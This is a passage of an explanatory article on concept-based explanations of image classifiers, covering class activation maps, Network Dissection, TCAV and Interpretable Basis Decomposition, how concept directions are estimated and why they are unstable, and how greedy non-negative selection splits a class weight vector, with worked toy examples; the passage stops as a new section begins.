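# Decomposing the activations of vision networks into concept directions, and the instability of greedy selection

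## What is being decomposed: activations, class scores and heatmaps

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "living room" or "topiary garden". Concept decomposition explains one of those scores by writing a vector from inside the network as a weighted sum of directions that stand for nameable things, such as "hedge" or "sofa", and drawing a heatmap for each. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a method, IBD, that does this by adding one concept at a time. In 2021 Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili objected that selecting concepts this way can be inaccurate and unstable, and that IBD explains only convolutional layers.

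### From picture to score

A convolutional network is a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the layer below and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. This produces a feature map, a coarse grid over the picture in which each cell holds a list of numbers called the activation vector. The numbers from a single filter across the whole grid make up a channel, often called a "unit" in papers. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, the last convolutional layer has 256 channels on a 13 × 13 grid, so it represents the picture as 169 vectors of 256 numbers each.

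Many later networks get from the grid to a class by averaging. Write A(x, y) for the activation vector in the cell at column x and row y, and N for the number of cells. Global average pooling computes a single vector for the whole image:

a = (1/N) Σ A(x, y)

The last layer then gives class k the score

h_k(a) = w_k·a + b_k

Here w_k is the class weight vector, which is fixed after training, and b_k is a constant. Softmax then turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division as a backbone that extracts features and a head that classifies them. It reports that most explanation research works on the head and the features it receives, while work on the backbone is at an early stage and focuses mainly on the top layers, which are more likely to carry meaning. IBD belongs to the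 first group because, in its basic form, it decomposes w_k. It therefore explains how the network uses its final features, but not how it computed them.

### Directions and residuals

The dot product in the score multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. If q is a vector of length 1, then q·a measures how far a extends along q. It is zero when the two are perpendicular and negative when a points away from q. A "direction" is a vector whose length doesn't matter, so people usually scale it to length 1.

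A toy network with two channels shows what this buys. Let the class "topiary garden" have the weight vector w = (2, 1) and a constant of zero, and let some image produce a = (3, 1). The score is 2×3 + 1×1 = 7. Now suppose that the direction q = (0.6, 0.8) stands for "hedge". Since w·q = 2, the multiple of q that comes closest to w is 2q = (1.2, 1.6). What remains is the residual, r = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to q; any other multiple of q would leave a longer remainder. The score splits along with the vector:

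w·a = 2(q·a) + r·a = 5.2 + 1.8 = 7

So "hedge" accounts for 5.2 of the 7 points, and 1.8 points have no name.

Suppose we add a second direction, p = (1, 0), for "sculpture". Two directions that do not lie on one line can build any vector in a plane, so the residual vanishes: w = 1.25q + 1.25p. The contribution of "hedge" falls from 5.2 to 3.25, and "sculpture" contributes 3.75, although the network and image are unchanged. Because the two directions overlap (their dot product is 0.6), part of what was attributed to "hedge" is now attributed to "sculpture". A coefficient therefore depends on the whole set of chosen concepts, which will matter for stability.

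### Class activation maps

Because the score is linear and the pooling is an average, the two steps can change places. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this to turn a class score into a picture. Put the definition of a into the score, leave out the constant, and move w_k inside the sum:

w_k·a = w_k·(1/N) Σ A(x, y) = (1/N) Σ w_k·A(x, y)

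The cell (x, y) adds w_k·A(x, y)/N to the score of class k. The class activation map, or CAM, plots the values w_k·A(x, y) over the grid, enlarged to the size of the image. (The 2015 paper uses sums where this derivation uses averages, which changes only the scale.) In the toy network, suppose the image has four cells with the vectors (6, 2), (5, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 0). Their average is (3, 1), as before. The map has the values 14, 10, 4 and 0, which average to the score, 7.

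CAM locates objects surprisingly well for a method that needs only class labels. On the 2014 ImageNet localisation test, where a system must name an object and draw a box round it, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues reached an error of 37.1% with five guesses allowed, without training on boxes. AlexNet with full box supervision had an error of 34.2%. CAM requires the network to end in average pooling and one linear layer. AlexNet and VGG, another standard network, end in several dense layers, so the researchers removed those and retrained. In most cases, classification accuracy fell by one or two percentage points. AlexNet's five-guess error rose more, from 19.5% to 26.3%, until two extra convolutional layers brought it back to 20.9%.

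A CAM depends on the class. For one photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat lower part. But neither map shows whether the network responded to the region's shape, colour, texture or an object inside it, so the viewer has to guess. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports that heatmaps for different bird species usually highlight the head or upper body and look almost identical, so a reader cannot tell from them which colour or marking decided the classification.

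Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. They tested each network on pictures without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. They then showed heatmaps to 50 online workers, who rated the importance of each. The workers' ratings were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and the workers were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The heatmaps came from two methods based on pixel gradients, so the experiment did not test CAM directly, but a CAM is also a map without verbal labels.

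### Naming channels

One way to name a channel is to find out what it responds to. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this in *Network Dissection* using Broden, a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most labels come with outlines of the things they name. For each channel, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. They then enlarged the channel's activation map to the size of the image, kept the area above the threshold and compared it with the outline of every concept. They measured agreement by intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, with both areas summed over the dataset. A channel counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this value exceeds 0.04.

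That is a low bar, but the labels are not arbitrary. Among the channels that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels as descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by people. Bau and colleagues also rotated the activation space at random. A rotation loses no information, because a later layer can undo it, yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. At least in that network, single channels therefore line up with human concepts far better than random directions do. This alignment is fragile. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, found that batch normalisation, a common training aid, reduced the alignment markedly while slightly raising accuracy.

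The extended paper also used the named channels to explain single predictions. A linear score is the sum of each channel's weight times its activation, so one can rank the channels by their contributions and report the labels of the top few. For an image classified as "gardening", the top channels were detectors for a person, an arm, a plate and a potted plant. This already joins a name to a heatmap, but it explains a prediction only through individual channels. Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any concept that several channels represent jointly, along with anything absent from Broden.

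### Testing one concept direction at a time

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), published by Kim and colleagues in 2018, uses directions that need not correspond to single channels. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and the vector v perpendicular to its boundary becomes the direction for "striped". The directional derivative ∇h_k·v measures how the "zebra" score h_k changes when the activations move slightly along v. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which this derivative is positive. Since any set of images yields a vector, even a random set, the researchers repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

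TCAV can test any concept for which someone can find pictures; for some tests 30 were enough. What it does not give is an account of how a score adds up. The toy network shows why. On the pooled vector a, the derivative of the score is simply w, so the sensitivity to a direction v is w·v. That comes to 2 for "hedge" and also 2 for "sculpture". Both concepts pass. But if one used these two numbers as weights, the contributions would be 2×2.6 = 5.2 and 2×3 = 6, together 11.2 points of a score that is only 7. Where directions overlap, separate tests count the shared evidence twice. (On this last layer the derivative is also the same for every image, so the TCAV score could only be 0 or 1; the method has more to offer in earlier layers, where the derivative varies.)

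### Joining the heatmap to the name

IBD takes labelled directions, as TCAV does, but fits several of them to the class weight vector together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call TCAV concurrent work and name this as the difference. Their dictionary holds 660 object and part concepts from Broden, each with a direction from a trained concept classifier, and a greedy procedure picks a few of them for each class. The outcome is

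w_k = s_1q_1 + … + s_nq_n + r

with coefficients s that may not be negative, on the grounds that people find "a bit less sofa" hard to interpret. Taking the dot product with a splits the score into one contribution per concept, plus that of the residual and the constant. Taking it with A(x, y) in every cell gives one heatmap per concept, and all these maps, weighted by their coefficients and added to the map of the residual, make up the CAM again. The class weight vector does not change from image to image, so all images of "living room" share one list of concepts and coefficients. Only the contributions and the heatmaps differ. (An extension to networks with dense layers gives up this property, because it decomposes a gradient that depends on the image.)

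Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe CAM and Network Dissection as extreme cases of their own scheme. CAM leaves the basis unchanged and shows the whole of w_k as a single map. Network Dissection always uses the same basis, with one direction per channel. The four cells of the toy image show the three side by side, here with "hedge" as the only chosen concept and every map already weighted:

| Cell | Activation vector | CAM | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | "Hedge" | Residual |
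|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (6, 2) | 14 | 12 | 2 | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| Top right | (5, 0) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Bottom left | (1, 2) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4.4 | −0.4 |
| Bottom right | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | (3, 1) | 7 | 6 | 1 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

In every row the two channel columns add up to the CAM, and so do the last two columns. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call their explanations faithful to the network because this sum is exact. But the sum would be exact for any directions, even meaningless ones, because the residual makes up the difference. So the size of the residual also matters, as does whether the chosen names are right.

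In the paper's opening example, a prediction of "topiary garden", "hedge" contributes 20.99%, "palm" 7.57% and "tail" 6.60%. "Brush", "sculpture", "sheep" and "flower" contribute less, and the residual, the part not assigned to any named concept, is 45.97%. ("Tail" and "sheep" may appear because the hedges are clipped into animals, though that is a guess about the picture.) For a "living room", "wall" contributes 24.8% and "sofa" 9.3%, with a residual of 40.2%. Both residuals are lower than the mean of 65.9% for scene classification with ResNet50, a deeper convolutional network.

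### From convolutional networks to transformers

CAM dates from 2015, and Network Dissection, TCAV and IBD from 2017 and 2018. Their inventors tested all four on convolutional networks. Large vision transformers have since become a main object of study. For instance, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares six models, all transformers, and finds the large pretrained ones harder for people to interpret than a supervised model of the same size. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector, called a token, which its layers update using the other tokens. The grid of patch tokens replaces the feature map. To represent the whole image, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses either the average of the patch vectors or an extra token, the CLS token, depending on the model.

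*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) decomposes the activations, whereas IBD decomposes the class vector, but much of the arithmetic is the same. The paper studies DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, which represents an image by 261 tokens of 768 numbers each. It approximates the activations as ZD, where the rows of D are concept directions and Z holds the strength of each concept in each token. These directions come from the activations and have no names. A linear classifier with weights W then gives the scores (ZD)Wᵀ = Z(DWᵀ), where the entries of DWᵀ are dot products between concept directions and class weight vectors.

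Fel and colleagues have since concluded that single channels are the wrong place to look for concepts, because one channel often responds to several unrelated things and a network may represent more features than it has channels. This is consistent with the rotation test, which showed that channels beat random directions in AlexNet but left open whether some other set of directions would do better. The CAM derivation does not apply to transformers that use a CLS token as the image vector. It requires that vector to be an average over positions, which a CLS token is not, so the class score does not split into one term per patch.

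## How concept directions are learned from labelled images

In the toy example, the direction for "hedge" was given. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which mixture of several hundred channels corresponds to a hedge, so IBD estimates it from pictures in which people have outlined hedges. Every name in an IBD explanation depends on the quality of these estimates.

### From outlines to 660 directions

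The outlines come from Broden, the collection Network Dissection also uses. Zhou and colleagues wanted to explain high-level features, so they kept only Broden's objects and object parts, whose labels come from three older datasets (ADE20K, Pascal Context and Pascal Parts). They also dropped every concept with fewer than ten images, which left 660 concepts and about 30,000 images for training and testing combined.

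The feature map is much coarser than a hand-drawn outline, so Zhou and colleagues shrank the masks to the size of the map and gave each cell the label of the nearest mask pixel. In AlexNet, one image yields 169 training examples, each of which pairs a cell's activation vector with the list of concepts present in that cell. Small labelled regions can disappear at this step because a single pixel decides a cell's label.

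For each concept c, a logistic classifier then estimates from one activation vector the probability that the cell shows the concept:

P(c present) = σ(w_c·A(x, y) + b_c)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights w_c are the same at every position. A cell can show several concepts at once, for instance a sofa and its armrest, so Zhou and colleagues trained each of the 660 classifiers separately.

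Most cells do not contain any given concept, so the researchers kept negatives from overwhelming the training sets by fixing the ratio at twenty negative examples to one positive. They chose the negatives through five rounds of hard negative mining, in which cells that the classifier wrongly accepts become training examples for the next round. For "sofa", these might be cells showing armchairs or beds, which take much finer features to distinguish from sofas than sky does.

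The last step is to standardise the weights:

q_c = (w_c − w̄) / ‖w_c − w̄‖

where w̄ is the mean weight vector. The length of w_c reflects the conditions of training more than the concept, so scaling every direction to length 1 makes the coefficients of different concepts comparable. Subtracting the mean removes what the classifiers have in common. It also means that adding concepts to the dictionary, or dropping some, shifts all the other directions a little.

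### What classifier accuracy leaves open

Zhou and colleagues tested the classifiers on a separate set of Broden images. They used average precision, which ranks the test examples by the classifier's output and is 1 if all true examples come before all false ones. The mean over the concepts rises with the depth of the network:

| Network (trained on the scene dataset Places365) | Mean average precision |
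|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.625 |
| VGG16 | 0.691 |
| ResNet18 | 0.784 |
| ResNet50 | 0.804 |

These are decent figures, but a mean over 660 concepts can hide some very poor ones. Even for a single concept, a high value shows only that the classifier has found something that accompanies the concept in Broden. (Strictly, the figures also belong to w_c, whereas IBD uses the shifted direction q_c, which ranks cells somewhat differently.)

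To see what the classifiers respond to outside Broden, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, took those that Zhou and colleagues had trained for ResNet18 and ran them on 10,000 validation images from Places365. They then inspected the images with the highest and lowest outputs. The classifiers for "sheep", "cow" and "elephant" all responded most strongly to dirt fields, such as a horse race track, and some images ranked highest for more than one animal. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili infer that the network has merged the animals into one general "animal" concept by its last layer, because the kind of animal doesn't matter for recognising scenes. That would explain why the classifiers confuse the three animals, but it explains the dirt less well. A simpler guess is that the animals in Broden often stand on bare ground.

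This check covered only three concepts, with five top images each. Places365 is a scene dataset and may contain few elephants. If so, the top images for "elephant" would have to include other things. Still, the unreliable names do appear in IBD's explanations, which rank "elephant" as the fifth most important concept for the class "raft", and "bidet" as fifth for "staircase" and sixth for "beauty salon".

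A more systematic experiment suggests that the problem is common. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 Broden objects on ResNet50 activations, using 50 images with each object and 50 without it. For each object, they then collected 50 images that the classifier had wrongly accepted and trained a second classifier to separate these from ordinary negatives. The second "horse" classifier, for example, had no horses among its positive examples. On test images, the second classifiers still detected the real objects with a mean accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first ones and 50% for guessing.

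The two directions for each object were also similar, with a mean cosine of 0.62. The cosine is the dot product of two vectors of length 1, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", which are found in the same room, had a cosine of only 0.44. So much of what an ordinary classifier picks up is the setting. When the researchers generated images to activate the "car" direction as strongly as possible, the images contained bits of road and vegetation.

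IBD's classifiers should do better than these because they learn from masks that outline the concept and apply the same weights at every position. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested both features and found that they generally bring a direction closer to the intended concept. For example, a "car" direction trained on masks responded more to shiny metal than to roads. Hard negative mining should also help, because it feeds mistakes such as responding to roads back into training. But an activation vector in a late layer depends on an area of the image much larger than its own cell. The ground beneath a cow can therefore influence the "cow" classifier even if the mask excludes it, which is consistent with the dirt fields.

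### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" makes sense if the network recognises toilets and bathtubs on the way to recognising bathrooms. One would then expect the concepts to be easier to learn than the class. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this by training linear classifiers for the Broden concepts on the features of a ResNet18. They compared the results with the network's performance on the 365 scene classes, using a version of average precision that treats every concept and class as equally rare, at one image in 365. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the classes. (These figures are not comparable with the 0.784 above, which comes from single cells and lacks this correction.)

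Ramaswamy and colleagues then ran IBD on ten randomly chosen scene classes and examined the five concepts with the largest coefficients for each class. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than the class they helped explain. For "bathroom" and "kitchen", all five were harder. "Art gallery" scored 27.4%, but its explanation included "frame" at 2.5% and "sculpture" at 0.7%.

A network is unlikely to infer "art gallery" from sculptures if its features barely reveal whether there is a sculpture. However, a low score could also reflect a shortage of labelled data, since the test included concepts with little more than ten positive images. In that case the network may represent sculptures well even though the estimated direction is poor. Either way the direction's name is unreliable, so Ramaswamy and colleagues' recommendation to use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class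 seems sensible.

People struggle with long lists of concepts too. In the same work, 125 online participants saw photographs, marked which of the listed concepts were present and then guessed the network's prediction from an explanation in the form of a weighted sum. They found 71.7% of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts but only 56.8% when it had 32, and the median time per image rose from 17 to 46 seconds. They guessed the prediction correctly 64.8% of the time with 8 concepts and 60.0% when they saw only example images of each class, a small gap given how much participants varied. Most preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. The explanations came from a simple regression on concept labels, but IBD's have the same form. A dictionary of 660 concepts is therefore usable only if the selection step keeps the list short.

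### Why a direction changes with its training data

When there are few images and many channels, the data do not determine a single direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that all 148 of their concepts were perfectly separable on the training images, so many different weight vectors fitted equally well. The vector that training produces depends on details such as the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

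The choice of negatives adds random variation, and here there is a precise result. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, consider a classifier with a fixed set of concept images and N randomly drawn negatives. Let β_N be its weight vector. They prove, under fairly mild conditions, that as N grows

√N (β_N − β_∞) → Normal(0, Σ)

As the number of negatives N grows, the vector converges to a limit β_∞. Its distribution around that limit is approximately normal, with variance proportional to 1/N, so ten times as many negatives give a tenth of the variance. In a test with 50 vectors at each of several values of N between 10 and 300, the variance fell roughly as predicted in ResNet-50, in three other image classifiers (one of them a vision transformer) and in models for text and tables. For a given computing budget, the most stable directions came from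 subtracting the mean activation of the negatives from that of the concept images, without training a classifier.

But stable directions did not always produce stable explanations. The TCAV score counts the images for which a derivative is positive, and in most settings its variance eventually stopped falling as Wenkmann and Garreau added negatives. They attribute this to images whose derivative is close to zero, where a tiny change in the direction flips the sign. The same could happen wherever a method turns a continuous quantity into a yes-or-no decision, as IBD does when it chooses concepts.

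Adding negatives also does not change β_∞, which depends on the concept images and on the pool that supplies the negatives. This dependence matters much more. Ramaswamy and colleagues learned directions for 32 concepts twice, from ADE20K and from Pascal, for the same ResNet18. The classifiers worked well on both datasets, with a mean area under the ROC curve (the chance of ranking a random positive above a random negative) of 92% and 88%. Yet the two directions for the same concept had a mean cosine of only about 0.08, and the cosine for "rock" was slightly negative. ResNet18's last layer has 512 channels, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.04.

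The likely cause is that the same objects appear alongside different things in the two datasets. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20K images. Bedroom pictures in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, whereas those in ADE20K show the whole room. A classifier for "bed" gains from using features of whatever usually appears with beds, which may be sleepers in Pascal and lamps and curtains in ADE20K.

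Changing the dataset also changed other kinds of explanation. A regression on concept labels explained the class "hockey arena" with "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" when the images came from ADE20K, and with "plaything" and "road" when they came from Pascal. Network Dissection labelled 123 channels with both datasets, and around half received clearly different names. One channel was labelled a pool table detector using ADE20K and a horse detector using Pascal.

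IBD draws on both sources, so its directions are presumably compromises between the two. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with classifiers trained on masks, which depend less on context, and the disagreement might be smaller for them. They advise choosing concept images that resemble the network's training data, but concede that few datasets have concept labels. Neither half of Broden closely matches Places365. When they retrained the last layer of a Places365 network to reproduce its original predictions, it reached 75.7% accuracy on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal.

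### Concepts that a linear classifier misses

A concept may also have no single direction, because the network represents it in a way that no flat boundary can separate. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili built such a case. They trained an AlexNet to distinguish cats from dogs in captioned photographs. Every cat photograph had "cat" written on it and every dog photograph had "dog", at random angles and sizes. They then used two classifiers to detect the caption from the third layer's activations. One was linear, and the other was a copy of all the network's later layers, which started from the network's own weights and was retrained for this task.

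By design, a "cat" caption rules out the class "dog", and the absence of that caption implies "dog". Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili scored both relations on a scale where 0.5 means no measurable connection. The scores were 0.78 and 0.89 with the nonlinear classifier. With the linear one, the two relations scored about the same as their opposites, so the scores did not reveal the connection built into the data.

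The experiment covers one planted concept in one early layer, but it shows that a linear classifier can fail even when the information is present. This objection is weaker against the basic form of IBD, which works on the last layer. The class score there is a linear function of the activations, so information that no linear classifier can extract is not useful for computing the class score either. The objection is stronger for earlier layers and for networks with several dense layers after the feature map.

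### Detecting a concept and adding it

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) assigns each concept two directions. The encoding direction is what the network adds to an activation vector when the concept is present. The dot product of the decoding direction with the activation vector recovers how much of the concept is there. The weight vector of even a perfect linear classifier does not point in the encoding direction.

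A toy network with two channels shows why the encoding and decoding directions differ. Suppose that a unit of "sheep" adds (1, 0) to the activation vector and a unit of "grass" adds (1, 1). A cell with α units of sheep and β units of grass then has the vector (α + β, β). Its dot product with the encoding direction for "sheep", (1, 0), is α + β, which depends on the amount of grass as well as sheep. Its dot product with (1, −1) is α, so (1, −1) is the decoding direction. It lies 45 degrees from the encoding direction because it has to cancel out the contribution of grass. A classifier trained to detect sheep will tend towards (1, −1).

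IBD takes its directions from the weights of classifiers, so they are decoding directions. These are the right choice for the heatmaps, which are meant to show where a concept is. They also suit the decomposition, because the class weight vector is a set of classifier weights too. However, a coefficient does not measure the effect of the concept, such as how much the score would rise if the image contained more sheep. That effect is the dot product of the class weight vector with the encoding direction.

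Let the class "pasture" have the weight vector (1, 1). Adding a unit of sheep raises its score by 1, and adding a unit of grass raises it by 2. The decoding direction for "grass" is (0, 1), and with both decoding directions in the dictionary the decomposition is

(1, 1) = 1·(1, −1) + 2·(0, 1)

Apart from the scaling to length 1, the coefficients equal the two effects. Without "grass" in the dictionary, the best coefficient for "sheep" is 0, because the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, and the whole class vector becomes residual. Yet adding sheep still raises the score by 1. An incomplete dictionary can therefore leave part of a concept's effect in the residual, and since IBD's residuals are large, that part could be large too. Doumanoglou and colleagues avoid this problem by using both directions. Their heatmaps multiply the concept's effect on the class, computed from the encoding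 direction, by the amount of the concept in each cell, computed from the decoding direction.

A simple way to estimate an encoding direction from labelled images is to subtract the mean activation without the concept from the mean activation with it. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared such differences with classifier weights in *Navigating Neural Space*, using three image datasets in which they controlled the concept, for example by inserting a timestamp into photographs of skin lesions. Because they had each image with and without the concept, they could measure the true change in activation. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the classifier weights were, while the weights better separated images with the concept from those without it.

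A difference of means, however, gives the true direction only if everything else in the pictures is independent of the concept. If the toy images with sheep also contain one more unit of grass on average, the difference is (2, 1) instead of (1, 0). Such pairings are common in natural photographs. Still, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the two kinds of direction usually led to indistinguishable visualisations on Broden concepts.

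*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) discusses the same distinction and states that the activations must vary equally in all directions for the two directions to coincide. It also points out a problem with checking an explanation by deleting a concept from the activations. Removing the component along the decoding direction leaves information that another linear classifier can recover. In the toy network, removing the component along (1, −1) turns (α + β, β) into (α/2 + β, α/2 + β), which still depends on the amount of sheep. Removing the component along (1, 0) leaves (0, β), which depends only on the amount of grass.

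## How a class vector is split by greedy selection

Once each of the 660 concepts has a direction, the next step is to choose the few that explain a given class. Zhou and colleagues make a separate selection for every class. They argue that good explanations depend on context, because the concepts that make up a living room are of little use for explaining an airport.

### Adding one concept at a time

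The aim is to approximate the class weight vector w_k by a sum of a few concept directions q_i with positive coefficients s_i. If the concepts are already fixed, finding the coefficients is a least-squares problem, which minimises the length of the residual r = w_k − Σ s_iq_i. If the coefficients could take any sign, the solution would be s = C⁺w_k, where the columns of C are the chosen directions and C⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse. Requiring positive coefficients makes the problem non-negative least squares, which has no such formula but can be solved quickly with standard routines.

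Choosing the concepts is much harder. There are about 10¹⁶ ways to pick seven out of 660, far too many to try them all for each class. So Zhou and colleagues build the set greedily. Given n chosen concepts, they try every unused concept c, refit all n + 1 coefficients, and keep the concept that leaves the shortest residual:

next concept = argmin_c min_{s ≥ 0} ‖w_k − (s_1q_1 + … + s_nq_n + s_{n+1}q_c)‖

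The inner minimum finds the best coefficients for one candidate, and "argmin" picks the candidate with the smallest result. (The original formula has s > 0, but under a strict inequality there may be no minimum. Allowing zero solves this, and a concept with a coefficient of zero simply drops out.) In pseudocode:

```
chosen = empty set;  r = w
repeat:
    for each unused concept c:
        fit w by the directions in chosen + c, all coefficients >= 0
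        error(c) = length of what remains
    best = concept with the smallest error
    if error(best) is not smaller than the length of r: stop
    add best to chosen;  keep the refitted coefficients s
    r = w - (sum of s_i q_i over chosen)
    if chosen has reached the size limit: stop
return chosen, s, r
```

The two stopping lines are additions, explained below. Picking seven concepts this way takes 4,599 small fits per class, or about 1.7 million for the 365 classes of Places365. That is manageable, especially since each network needs it only once. The released code, CSAILVision's *IBD*, includes a precomputed file, decompose.npy, presumably for this reason.

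Refitting can change the coefficient of an earlier concept, or even reduce it to zero, but the procedure never replaces an earlier concept with a better one. This causes the problem discussed in the next section.

### A worked selection, and how OMP differs

A toy network has three channels and a class "living room" with the weight vector w = (10, 3, 2). The dictionary holds four directions of length 1: "sofa" (1, 0, 0), "armchair" (0.8, 0.6, 0), "lamp" (0, 0, 1) and "bed" (0.6, −0.8, 0).

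For a single direction of length 1, the best coefficient is its dot product with w, and the concept with the largest positive dot product leaves the shortest residual. The values are 10 for "sofa", 9.8 for "armchair", 3.6 for "bed" and 2 for "lamp". So "sofa" comes first, with a coefficient of 10, and the residual is (0, 3, 2), which has a length of 3.61. The second step compares the other three:

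| Candidate | Dot product with the residual | New residual length, any sign | New residual length, coefficients ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armchair | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Lamp | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Bed | −2.4 | 2 | 3.61 |

IBD picks "armchair". The refitted approximation is 6 × sofa + 5 × armchair, with a residual of (0, 0, 2). A third step would add "lamp" with a coefficient of 2 and reduce the residual to zero.

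Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), another greedy method, picks the direction whose dot product with the current residual has the largest absolute value, and only then refits all the coefficients. Here it would pick "bed", whose dot product has an absolute value of 2.4. If only positive dot products were allowed, it would pick "lamp". So the three rules select three different second concepts from the same dictionary.

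IBD adds the restriction on signs to an older rule. According to *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares* (2011), statisticians call that rule forward selection, while in signal processing it is called orthogonal least squares (OLS) and several other names. In the pseudocode for OMP and OLS in *Comparison of some commonly used algorithms for sparse signal reconstruction* (2019), the two methods refit in the same way and differ only in how they select.

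A short calculation shows where the difference comes from. After a least-squares fit, the residual r is perpendicular to all the chosen directions. Let u be the part of a candidate q that is also perpendicular to them, in other words the part that is new. Adding q reduces the squared length of the residual by

(r·q)² / ‖u‖²

OLS maximises this whole fraction, whereas OMP maximises only the numerator. For "armchair", u is (0, 0.6, 0), so the reduction is 1.8² / 0.6² = 9. For "lamp" it is 2² / 1² = 4. With IBD's restriction, the formula holds as long as all refitted coefficients are positive. In the first step nothing has been chosen, so ‖u‖ is 1 for every candidate and OMP and OLS agree. As *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Orthogonal Least Squares* (2016) points out, the denominator matters from the second step on and makes OLS harder to analyse. Theorems about OMP therefore don't automatically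 apply to IBD.

The denominator also affects what an explanation looks like. OMP tends to skip a concept that resembles one already chosen, because little of it is new and its dot product with the residual is therefore small. OLS divides that dot product by the size of the new part, so it is more likely to list "armchair" after "sofa", even though the two directions have a cosine of 0.8. "Armchair" then needs a large coefficient to contribute its small new part, and because the two directions overlap, the coefficient of "sofa" drops from 10 to 6.

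### Why the coefficients must be positive

Zhou and colleagues banned negative coefficients to keep explanations easy to understand, which rules out "bed" in the toy example. If negative coefficients were allowed, 12.25 × sofa − 3.75 × bed would leave exactly the same residual as "sofa" and "armchair" do.

But the version with "bed" is informative. A classifier has to tell living rooms from bedrooms, so it makes sense for a bed to count against "living room". IBD cannot express this directly. If the dictionary had no "armchair", IBD's best decomposition would be 10 × sofa + 2 × lamp, leaving (0, 3, 0) as an unnamed residual. If negative coefficients were allowed, "sofa", "lamp" and "bed" would reproduce the class vector exactly.

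The captioned photographs of Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili are a more realistic case. In that dataset, the caption "cat" ruled out the class "dog" by design. An IBD explanation of "dog" could never list that caption as evidence against the class, even with a perfect concept direction for the caption. Because classifiers choose between classes, such evidence is probably common, and it may make up part of a large residual.

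### When to stop

Greedy selection needs a rule for when to stop. *Model Identification of a Network as Compressing Sensing* (2011) describes two usual choices for OLS, which are to stop when the residual is short enough or after a fixed number of steps. Zhou and colleagues ask for a small number of concepts but don't give a stopping rule in their paper. The README for CSAILVision's code doesn't give one either, though it explains where to change the default parameters. In the "topiary garden" example, seven named concepts and the residual together account for the whole score, which could result from either a fixed limit of seven or a threshold on the residual.

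The procedure must stop when no unused concept has a positive dot product with the residual, because adding another concept with a positive coefficient can't shorten the residual. The conditions for an optimal non-negative fit imply that the residual is then as short as fitting the whole dictionary at once would make it, so the order in which the concepts were added no longer affects it. However, reaching this point could take hundreds of concepts, which would make the explanation too long to be readable.

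So the limit is a choice, and it affects the coefficients as well as the length of the list. In the toy example, "sofa" has a coefficient of 10 if the selection stops after one concept and 6 if it stops after two. To reproduce or compare IBD explanations, you therefore need to know the stopping rule.

The selection uses only the class vector and the dictionary, so one can study it without images. Zhou and colleagues do this for several scene classes. In ResNet18, some classes share the concept "cliff" with different coefficients. For "shoe shop", "shoe" is important in all the networks they compare, while VGG16 adds "boot" and "price tag", and AlexNet adds "glass" and "check-in-desk". They take this to show that the networks use different rules for the same class. That may be right, but part of the difference could come from the dictionaries, since each network has its own set of estimated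 concept directions.

### Splitting the score of an image

To explain a particular prediction, substitute the decomposition of w_k into the class score:

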